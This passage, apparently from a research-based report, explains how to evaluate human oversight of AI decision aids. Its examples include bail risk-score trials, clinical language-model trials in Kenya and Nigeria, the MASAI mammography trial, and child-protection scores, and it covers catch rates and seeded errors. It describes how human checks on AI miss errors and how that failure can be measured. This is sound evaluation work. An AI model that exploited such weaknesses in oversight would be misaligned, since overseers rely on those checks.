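In the counts from Dane County that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2024, the recommendation was a signature bond in 64.1% of all cases. Among cases where the judge saw the recommendation, 57.3% had both a recommendation for a signature bond and a signature bond. The difference is 6.8 percentage points, so the range is at most about 14 points wide if both kinds of error are weighted equally. Information about each case, such as the defendant's age and criminal record, can narrow it further. Sampling error adds some uncertainty at both ends.

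A similar trial in Utah shows how much agreement between judges and the score matters. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases in four counties where judges were much harsher than the score. The recommendation was release without cash bail in about 65% of cases, but even when judges saw the score, the cases where they followed that recommendation made up only 18% of all cases. Without further information about the cases, the same formula would give a range more than 90 points wide, which would be almost useless for deciding whether the score or the judge does better.

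### What the trial found

In an analysis published in September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues examined 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. They found no significant change in the error rate, misses or needless bail when the judge saw the score. They describe the results as an illustration of the method because the data are incomplete.

Slides by Ben-Michael and colleagues give enough detail to repeat the basic calculation for new crimes. The slides' counts come from a slightly different version of the data, in which 28% of people were arrested for a new crime, compared with 25% in the published article.

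| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |

Misses fell by 1.1 percentage points and needless bail by 0.7. Counting both errors equally, the error rate fell by 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 5.5. The same calculation gives a rise of 0.8 points for missed court dates and 2.0 points for violent crime, both small enough to be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their own estimates, which adjust for the characteristics of each case, relatively precise. But these simple figures suggest that the sample was too small to rule out an improvement of several points, which would matter to a court.

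Following the score alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge imposed, but whether it would have been worse overall depends on the outcome measured and how much weight each kind of error gets. For new crimes, the data favour the judge only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. In the 2024 version of the paper, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. If both errors count equally, the judge was clearly better on violent crime, and the results for the other two outcomes were inconclusive. The score was never clearly better, even when the researchers made one kind of error count 100 times as much as the other.

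The result for violent crime partly reflects how rare it was. About 5% of people were arrested for a violent crime, but the recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge required it in about 25%. If the only purpose of bail is to prevent violent crime, most of it is unnecessary whether the decision follows the recommendation or the judge, and the one that imposes bail more often is likely to score worse.

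Researchers can use the same trial to test any other rule, as long as they can work out what it would have decided in each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an early open language model, the information used to calculate the score and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It also chose cash bail needlessly far more often than the judge did. This result is weak evidence about newer models, and Llama 3 was not given the police affidavit or the lawyers' arguments.

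They also looked for cases in which seeing the score would help the judge. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with fairly high risk scores and a warning flag for violence. This would reduce the error rate by just one percentage point.

The complete trial also found little benefit. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported that the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with the second-highest risk score for new crimes, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of all people in the arm with the score were arrested for a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other arm, and chance could explain the difference. The number of days people spent in jail did not differ significantly either.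 Well before these results were published, a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, had announced that all eligible defendants in custody would have a score from January 2020.

Griffin and colleagues suggest that the score may be poor at telling high-risk people from low-risk people, because people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. But this comparison includes only people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended. If judges kept the riskiest of the high-scoring people in jail, those released would look safer than the whole high-scoring group. The selective-labels problem could therefore explain part of the similarity.

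### When bail makes no difference

Griffin and colleagues' other explanation is that bail deterred very few people. They estimate that only about 5% would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the judge decided.

If this is right, counting misses and needless bail gives an incomplete picture of the judge's decisions, because both counts depend only on how someone would behave on a signature bond. The method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even someone who would pay the bail and offend anyway. Preventing misses is therefore useful only to the extent that cash bail prevents crimes.

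Imai and colleagues propose considering the outcome under each possible decision. They sort people into four groups: those who would not offend under either decision, those who would offend under both, those whom cash bail would stop from offending, and those whom it would cause to offend. Someone could lose a job while in jail, for instance, and then turn to crime. A court could score each decision differently for each group, so that demanding bail from someone it can't deter counts as a harm.

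Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, because that would require seeing the same person under both decisions. Imai and colleagues show that researchers can still estimate the average loss if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome. They must also assume that, among people with the same recorded information, the judge's decision is unrelated to how those people would behave. The Dane County method doesn't need this assumption.

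The assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts. Without a live hearing, judges there based their decisions on the charges, a police affidavit, any online search of the person's criminal history and, in half the cases, the score. The researchers obtained the same material and used a language model to turn the text of the affidavits into data. A judge who remembered someone from an earlier case would still have known more than the researchers. The approach also requires that similar people received different decisions. If judges released no one in the most serious cases, there is nothing to compare.

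### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Researchers can sometimes get around selective labels without running a trial. If a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, a lenient judge's records show what happens to people whom a strict judge would have detained.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar people. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 offend. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 offend. Researchers know how all of the lenient judge's 900 behaved, so they can use an algorithm to rank them by risk and calculate what would have happened if the court had also held the riskiest 200. If 90 of those 200 offended, 90 offenders remain among the other 700. The algorithm would then have released as many people as the strict judge did, with 30 fewer offenders.

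Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the selective-labels problem in 2017 and proposed using differences between decision-makers in this way. Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to bail decisions in 2018. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that the method avoids having to guess every missing outcome. But the method tests the algorithm in combination with the lenient judge, who had already held 100 people, perhaps for reasons the algorithm couldn't see. An algorithm working alone might have released some of them. The method also can't test any rule that would release more people than the most lenient judge did.

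The same records can be used to estimate the risk of releasing people the judges would disagree about. The lenient judge released 200 more people and saw 60 more offenders, which suggests that 30% of the people only the lenient judge would release go on to offend. This estimate is valid only if the strict judge would detain everyone the lenient judge detains. If the strict judge is tougher on theft but the lenient judge is tougher on drugs, the 30% doesn't describe any particular group of people.

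Both calculations assume that judges affect behaviour only by deciding whom to release. If the strict judge also orders closer supervision for the people he releases, some of the difference in offences will come from the supervision. The calculations also need many cases per judge, since one unusual month could make a lenient judge look reckless. The records are also of limited use in trials of human oversight. They can show how an algorithm would have done only if they contain the information it needs, and they can't show how judges would have responded to its advice if none of them received it.

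Ben-Michael and colleagues list other studies that compare cases on either side of an algorithm's cut-off, or places that adopted an algorithm at different times. People who score just above a cut-off should be very similar to those just below it, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the decision. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, and it could be biased if someone can alter scores to move people across the cut-off.

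Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* does this for patients' neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. Expert estimates may be the only option for some patients, but experts who share the treating doctors' beliefs will tend to confirm the doctors' decisions.

### Checking a random sample

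If a wrong approval does little damage, an organisation can approve a random sample of the cases it would normally reject and record the outcomes. Suppose a bank's AI blocks 10,000 card payments of under €50 each month because it suspects fraud. The bank allows 200 of them, chosen at random. Customers later report 80 as fraudulent, and the other 120 turn out to be genuine. About 60% of the AI's blocks are therefore mistakes (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%), which is about 6,000 genuine payments a month. The test costs less than €4,000 in fraud.

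In a trial of oversight, the bank could do this both where the AI decides alone and where employees review its blocks. It would then know each system's error rate instead of only the difference between the two. The employees shouldn't know which payments the bank will allow, because they might take more care over the others.

Tax returns are easier to check, because a return is right or wrong as soon as the taxpayer files it. If an AI selects returns for inspection, the tax authority can also inspect a random sample of those the AI passed. This reveals the AI's misses without anyone taking a risk on a future outcome. Inspectors should preferably not know what the AI recommended, so that the recommendation doesn't affect how hard they look. They may still miss well-hidden income that the AI also missed.

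Organisations often prefer to check the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), an AI labels news articles and images and reports its confidence, and a person can be asked to verify each label. Checking low-confidence cases at a higher rate finds more errors per hour of work, but it also makes the error rate among checked cases higher than the overall error rate.

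The correction is to give each case a known chance of being checked and count each error in proportion to how many cases it represents. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 doubtful and 9,000 confident decisions. Staff check a random half of the doubtful ones and find 100 errors, and they check one in 50 of the confident ones and find nine. Of the 680 checked decisions, 16% were wrong. But each error among the doubtful decisions stands for two, and each error among the confident ones stands for 50:

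estimated errors = (100 × 2) + (9 × 50) = 650

The overall error rate is therefore about 6.5%, and more than two-thirds of the errors are among decisions the AI was confident about. The estimate for confident decisions is imprecise because it rests on only nine errors. If staff had never checked any confident decisions, they could not have estimated how many were wrong.

Random approval is harder to justify when the stakes are higher. A lender could offer small loans to a random sample of applicants it would normally reject, although the results might not apply to larger loans. A court can't release people at random if it believes they are dangerous. It could choose randomly between a signature bond and cash bail only when the judge sees equally good reasons for each. That would show how borderline defendants behave on a signature bond, but the defendants judges are most certain about would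 remain unobserved.

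## Which outcomes show whether people were better served?

Some outcomes come to light whatever staff decide about a case. A child with a broken arm usually reaches a hospital whether or not a social worker has visited the family, and a breast cancer that screening missed will usually cause symptoms eventually. Such outcomes avoid the selective-labels problem, and measuring them doesn't depend on the staff's opinion or the AI's output. But they are slow to appear and often rare, so many trials rely on quicker measures, such as how often staff follow the AI or how experts rate their notes. The quicker measures can lead to a different conclusion about the same AI.

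The table starts with the outcomes closest to the AI's advice and ends with those closest to the person it is supposed to help.

| Outcome | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | Whether staff follow the output | Whether the output was right |
| Ratings of written records | Whether the decision looks sound to an expert | Anything staff overlooked or didn't write down |
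| Independent re-examination | Whether another professional who sees the same person would decide the same way | Errors both professionals make |
| Objective tests | Whether the person had the condition | Conditions nobody tested for, and whether treatment helped |
| Later events | What happened to the person | Benefits that are small or take longer than the trial |

### Agreement with the AI

Managers at Penda Health in Kenya judged their language-model tool by the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues on this measure (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The share fell to about 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at about 40% among those for whom the tool ran in shadow mode, with its alerts hidden.

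Physicians later rated a sample of the visits without seeing the alerts. They found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis was red and in 21% where it was green. Resolved alerts were therefore associated with better care, but the final colour did not reliably show whether a diagnosis was correct. For the choice of medical tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. A clinician can also turn some alerts green by adding a missing detail to the notes, which may not change the patient's treatment.

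### Ratings of written records

The same study's main outcome was the error rate as judged by physicians. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a first month for clinicians to get used to it, those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. Diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%.

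The raters often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.23 on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error. This alone is unlikely to have produced the result. If raters flag a share *s* of real errors and wrongly flag a share *f* of sound visits, and both shares are the same in the two arms, then:

measured difference = (*s* − *f*) × true difference

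If *s* is 60% and *f* is 20%, a true difference of ten percentage points will look like four.

A more serious problem arises if the AI changes how the notes look to a rater. Suppose clinicians in both arms make errors in 30% of visits, and raters notice 60% of those errors. If the AI prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, raters might wrongly flag 15% of the sound visits instead of 20%. The measured error rate would then fall from 32% to 28.5%, a relative drop of 11%, even though care was no better. Penda's largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. Clinicians may have asked patients more questions or written down more of the answers.

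OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. Korom and colleagues also had two of OpenAI's language models rate the records. The physicians' ratings showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while the models' ratings showed reductions of 19% and 22%. The models may have rated more consistently, but they may also have given better ratings to notes that followed a language model's advice.

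Penda called patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the questions.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the later randomised trial at Penda, likewise found better notes but no significant reduction in treatment failure. Among patients with a fever, officers handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the AI and 46% without it, a difference that again could be due to chance. Patients were equally satisfied in both arms, though patients can rarely tell whether a diagnosis is right.

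The two studies could both be right. The first implies about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. The adjusted estimate from the second is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000, though it is also compatible with no benefit. These estimates are consistent if about one in 14 of the avoided errors would have led to treatment failure, which is plausible in clinics where most patients recover anyway.

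### The Nigerian study

An expert who only reads a patient's note can't see what its writer missed. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) therefore had a physician examine the same patients as 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano. These workers have a three-year diploma and are often the main source of care in understaffed public clinics.

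Each health worker examined a patient, wrote a plan, and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment, so bad advice from the model couldn't hurt anyone. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them. That evening or the next day, the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which one came after the model's comments.

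The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. For nearly the first four weeks, a software error made physicians always see and rate the original plan first. Because they tended to judge the first plan more harshly, this would have made the AI look better. The researchers therefore used ratings only from the 491 visits after the fix, 450 of which had complete ratings.

In 95% of visits, the health workers said the AI had helped them give better care. They changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits and their diagnoses in 41%. Three academic physicians also reviewed the plans for 59 patients, with two of them rating each plan. The table compares the physicians' ratings with the other evidence.

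| Source of the judgment | Measure | Original plan | After AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | Plan contains an error | 63% | 48% |
| Physicians who examined the same 59 patients | Plan contains an error | 93% | 90% |
| Physicians who examined all 450 patients | Plan contains an error | 64% | 63% |
| Laboratory tests | Wrong treatment decision for a tested condition | 7.4% | 7.0% |

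Only the academic physicians saw a statistically significant improvement. The result for all 450 patients is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about four percentage points fewer plans with errors to two points more. The examining physicians found slightly fewer plans that left out a needed medicine (36%, down from 38%) and slightly more useless tests (10 per 100 patients, up from 8).

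Chance could explain part of the gap between the two groups of physicians, because each estimate for the 59 patients is uncertain by several points. Those patients also don't represent all patients, because the researchers chose cases in which the examining physicians had rated the original plan very bad or had rated the two plans very differently. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to do more about high blood pressure, although it was listed as a low priority in the AI's instructions, and the academics gave the plans more credit for this than the examining physicians did.

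It isn't clear who was right. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The examining physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking tablets for a problem they hadn't come in about. Only following the patients' health for years could settle this, which wasn't possible in this study because no patient was treated according to either of the health worker's plans.

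After the AI's comments, health workers ordered fewer laboratory tests for malaria for patients who turned out not to have it. They also ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, of which only one was positive. Around 11% of the patients with a result were anaemic, so testing patients at random might have found more cases, although 27 tests are too few to be sure. The AI did not significantly increase the share of cases detected for any of the three conditions.

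The health workers did little to filter the AI's advice. The AI made 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the examining physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it away. They were more selective about what to tell patients, following 34% of the recommendations that matched the physician's plan more closely and 11% of those that departed from it. GPT-5 classified the recommendations, and its mistakes could have made the health workers look less discerning than they were. The comparison also relies on the physician's plan being correct, which it won't always have been.

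In one case, the AI advised a health worker to start malaria treatment only after a positive test. The health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so a rating based only on the treatment would not have shown the mistake.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening has a version of the selective-labels problem. Radiologists call back only some women for further tests, so at first nobody knows which of the others have a missed cancer. Some missed cancers are later diagnosed as interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. Women in both arms of a trial go to a doctor when they find a lump, so this outcome doesn't depend on anyone re-reading the scans.

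In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and it marked suspicious areas for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.1 without it. The higher detection rate didn't establish that women were better served, because some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. The researchers therefore waited until they could count the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

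*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women and excluded 19 of them. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI arm (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 under ordinary double reading (1.76 per 1,000).

Some interval cancers are missed at screening and others develop afterwards, as Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) explains. Random assignment should make new cancers about equally common in both arms, so they don't bias the difference between the arms, but they do shrink the percentage reduction. If 40 in each arm had developed after the scan, the number of missed cancers would have fallen from 53 to 42, a 21% reduction, compared with 12% for all interval cancers.

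The trial also measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly received a normal result, was 98.5% in both arms. Screening with AI therefore didn't find more cancers simply by calling back many more healthy women.

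Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

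*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reassuring, but small tumours can also be slow-growing. If the AI found cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the same women at the next screening. An excess that persisted over several rounds would suggest that many extra cancers were harmless.

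### How the non-inferiority test worked

An AI that reduces radiologists' work can be worth having even if it finds no more cancers. The MASAI researchers therefore set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading. Failing to find a significant difference would not have shown this, because a very small trial almost always fails to find one. The AI cut the number of readings by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

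A non-inferiority test uses a margin, which is the largest deterioration that would still be acceptable. In MASAI, the margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers, or about one more for every 2,800 women screened. The researchers calculated the ratio of the two interval-cancer rates and its 95% confidence interval. The AI arrangement would count as non-inferior if the whole interval was below 1.20.

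| Ratio of interval cancers with AI to those without | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 (MASAI) | 0.65 to 1.18 | Non-inferior, but not shown to be better |
| 0.80 (invented) | 0.68 to 0.94 | Better |
| 1.00 (invented) | 0.75 to 1.33 | Inconclusive |
| 1.10 (invented) | 1.03 to 1.17 | Worse, but still non-inferior |

As the last row shows, an arrangement can be clearly worse and still pass in a large enough trial if the difference is within the margin. The researchers therefore have to justify in advance how many additional interval cancers are acceptable in return for 44% less reading.

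MASAI narrowly passed its non-inferiority test. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI arm would have pushed the upper confidence limit above the margin of 1.20. The 12% reduction in interval cancers that many reports emphasised could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

If the two arrangements had been equally good, a trial with this many interval cancers would have had only about a one in four chance of passing. The number of interval cancers each arm needs for an 80% chance is approximately:

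interval cancers per arm = 2 × 7.84 / (ln 1.20)² = 472

At 1.76 per 1,000, that requires nearly 270,000 women in each arm. A trial the size of MASAI is therefore likely to pass only if the AI arrangement is actually better or chance favors it.

If some women in the AI arm of a non-inferiority trial receive double reading by mistake, the two arms become more alike, which can hide a harm. In an ordinary trial, the same mistake can hide a benefit. Suppose AI-supported reading raises interval cancers by 25%, but 30% of the women assigned to it get ordinary double reading instead. The measured increase will be only 17.5%, which is below the margin. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps this dilution, so researchers should also report the result for women whose scans were read as planned, even though those women may differ from the rest.

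### Why MASAI doesn't isolate the human check

MASAI compared two complete screening procedures, ordinary double reading and AI-supported screening. It had no arm with AI alone, with a single radiologist working without AI, or with two radiologists seeing the AI's marks on every scan.

The better sensitivity could have come from the marks, radiologists paying more attention to scans with a high score, or both. The same number of interval cancers could result whether the radiologists corrected many of the AI's errors or corrected very few while the AI found cancers they would have missed. A screening programme can use the trial to decide whether to adopt the whole arrangement, but not whether it could safely remove the remaining radiologist.

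The score is an imperfect way to decide which scans need a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the software version used in MASAI on past scans from Norway. About 13% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening scored below 10, as did 55% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read those scans. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening but to no more of the interval cancers, so an upgrade could change some of the trial's results but not others. Another reported limitation is that MASAI used mammography equipment from only one manufacturer (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

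### Hospital records in a child-protection trial

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, social workers have to decide quickly whether to investigate the family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested an algorithm that helps with this decision in a large Colorado county. The algorithm uses past records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely the authorities are to place the child in foster care within two years. It doesn't use the new allegation, which the social workers hear before they see the score.

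The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers could see the score for a randomly chosen group of households, and a household stayed in the same arm if someone reported it again. The team always made the decision, and workers noted the score in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available.

The agency's own records would have been a poor measure of success. The algorithm predicts foster placements, but the agency strongly influences who goes into foster care. If social workers trusted the score and placed more high-scoring children, the score would look more accurate even if it had led them to remove children who were safe at home. New reports about a family are also unreliable, because they depend on who is watching the family. In this trial, reports from the police fell by 12.5% and reports from schools and other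 education professionals rose by 7.6%, but chance could explain both changes.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. They excluded the first 30 days after each child entered the trial, since an investigation can itself lead to a medical examination. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. The p-value was 0.068, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. In an earlier version of the paper, Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall.

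An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not how to combine them. Most other ways of combining them gave similar results, though the weakest result had p = 0.100. Overall hospital use did not change significantly, so families in the arm with the score don't seem to have simply avoided hospitals.

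This is moderate evidence of a benefit, and the effect is surprisingly large. The score did not increase the number of investigations, which stayed at about 30% of children, so the benefit would have to come mainly from choosing different families to investigate. If the score led teams to change ten of the 30 investigations per 100 children, each change would have to prevent about a third of an injury visit, when the average child had only a sixth of one. This is possible if the changes reached the few children who are hurt repeatedly. The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

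Social workers were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score, so researchers who measured only agreement with the algorithm might have concluded that the social workers ignored it. But when the score was visible, the children they decided not to investigate later did slightly better in the hospital records than the corresponding children in the other arm, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited. Teams with the score also wrote more in their notes about who lived in the household and whether the family's situation had changed. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left teams more time for the new allegation.

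The trial measured uplift directly, but it had no algorithm-only arm because that would have been illegal and impractical. The researchers also concluded that social workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to estimate the algorithm's performance statistically.

A second trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors with the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The children may well have been safer, but that is hard to confirm from the agency's own records. A child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting, so reports could fall even if some of those children would have been safe at home.

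### Choosing the main outcome

An outcome that counts only one kind of error can make a bad policy look good. For example, a judge can reduce crime by setting high bail for everyone. MASAI avoided this problem by reporting specificity as well as interval cancers. In Colorado, the number of investigations stayed about the same, so the agency didn't get its result by intruding on more families.

Researchers should also choose one main outcome before the trial starts. If a trial tests 20 unrelated outcomes and the AI affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level. The plan for the Colorado trial in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their studies in advance, lists outcomes including new reports, removals from home, broken bones and vaccinations. Many of these are measured over several periods, from one month to three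 years.

The main outcome should usually be the one closest to the person's welfare that the trial is large enough to measure. A hospital testing an AI for fractures could count missed fractures that doctors find within a month of sending the patient home. It would need a much larger trial to learn whether fewer patients were left disabled. Outcomes earlier in the process are still worth recording because they can help explain the result. If fractures are still being missed, for example, the AI may have failed to detect them or doctors may have ignored its findings.

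When later events are too rare to compare, a second professional can re-examine a random sample of people on the same day, as physicians did for every patient in the Nigerian study in Kano. That study gained precision by comparing two plans for each patient, but a patient can receive only one of them, so testing whether the AI improves health still requires separate trial arms.

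## How can a trial measure whether overseers catch the AI's errors?

Decisions can improve when staff work with an AI even if the staff catch none of its mistakes. Suppose again that people are right in 80% of cases and the AI in 88%. An overseer who approved every AI output without reading it would also be right in 88% of cases, and a trial would show an improvement of eight percentage points. To find out whether overseers catch the AI's errors, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI was right and those where it was wrong.

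### Four rates

| | Person accepts the output | Person overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Accepting correct output | Overriding correct output |
| AI is wrong | Accepting wrong output | Overriding wrong output |

Each rate is a share of its row, so the two rates in a row add up to 100%. The share of wrong outputs that people override is the catch rate, *h*. The share of correct outputs that they override is the false-override rate, *f*. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, then:

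override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Many organisations record only the override rate, which can't show whether oversight works. In the invented offices below, staff review 1,000 cases each and override 3% of them.

| | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 30 | 27 | 3 | 6 |
| Office B | 150 | 27 | 3 | 126 |
| Office C | 30 | 1 | 29 | 58 |

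Office A has a good AI and attentive staff. Office B has a poor AI, and its staff miss more than four-fifths of the errors. In office C, the staff nearly double the number of errors. A manager who saw only the 3% might conclude that all three AIs were reliable, or that all three teams were inattentive.

When a decision has two options and both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. This is hard to achieve if the AI rarely errs. With an error rate of 1%, an overseer who catches 70% of the errors must override fewer than about one in 140 correct outputs to do more good than harm. If missing an error is ten times as bad as a needless override, she can override up to about one in 14. If there are more than two options, she may also replace one wrong answer with another, so researchers should score the final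 answer as well as the override.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians accepted the AI's wrong recommendations, while others dismissed its alerts or distrusted it. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. Without the AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case, but seeing its output only slightly reduced the cardiologists' misdiagnoses. Most of their errors involved a less obvious form of the disease, and they kept making these errors even when the AI indicated the right diagnosis.

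### When judges override an algorithm

Some of the most detailed evidence on overrides in real work comes from bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Their data came from one US city and began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They developed quasi-experimental methods to deal with the selective-labels problem. These methods use naturally occurring differences between cases instead of a field trial.

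They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. The 2025 journal version gives the same 90% figure.

Overriding a mostly accurate algorithm at random lowers accuracy considerably. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80% of 1,000 cases and a judge overrides 100 of them at random. About 20 overrides correct a mistake and 80 introduce one, so accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. The judge's catch rate and false-override rate are both 10%, which means the judge can't tell the algorithm's good recommendations from its bad ones. The Nigerian health workers came close to this pattern, following helpful and unhelpful advice at almost the same rate.

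If an organisation responds by letting only its best reviewers override the AI, it would first need to test them on new cases, because some will have good records by luck. If 50 reviewers each make ten overrides, with an even chance of being right each time, two or three of them would be right at least eight times on average.

The number of overrides also depends on pressures unrelated to the AI's accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little.

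In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice, for example, may have less to fear if that person commits a crime. A hospital that asked for a written reason for every override would probably see fewer overrides too, even if its AI hadn't improved.

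### Too few errors to count

The catch rate is hard to measure when an AI system is accurate, because overseers see few errors. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, 2,000 reviewed cases contain about 20 errors. If staff catch 14 of them, the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%, so staff could be missing half of the errors or only one in seven.

Comparing two configurations takes far more cases. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, a trial needs about 290 errors in each arm. At an error rate of 1%, that means about 29,000 reviewed cases per arm, before any allowance for clustering.

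Researchers also have to find the errors that staff missed. The 14 errors they caught are easy to identify, but the other six are hidden among nearly 2,000 approved cases. Checking a random 200 of those cases would find, on average, fewer than one of the six.

Researchers can solve both problems by planting known errors, called seeded errors, in the work stream. If staff catch 140 of 200 seeded errors, the catch rate is again 70%, but the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%. Because the researchers know where they put the errors, nobody has to search for the ones staff missed.

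That interval treats the 200 results as independent. If ten reviewers see 20 seeded errors each and the intracluster correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the interval widens to 58–80%.

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes requiring any executive who relies on human oversight to pass this test, and setting thresholds at which the AI must hand over to a person.

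### What airports do

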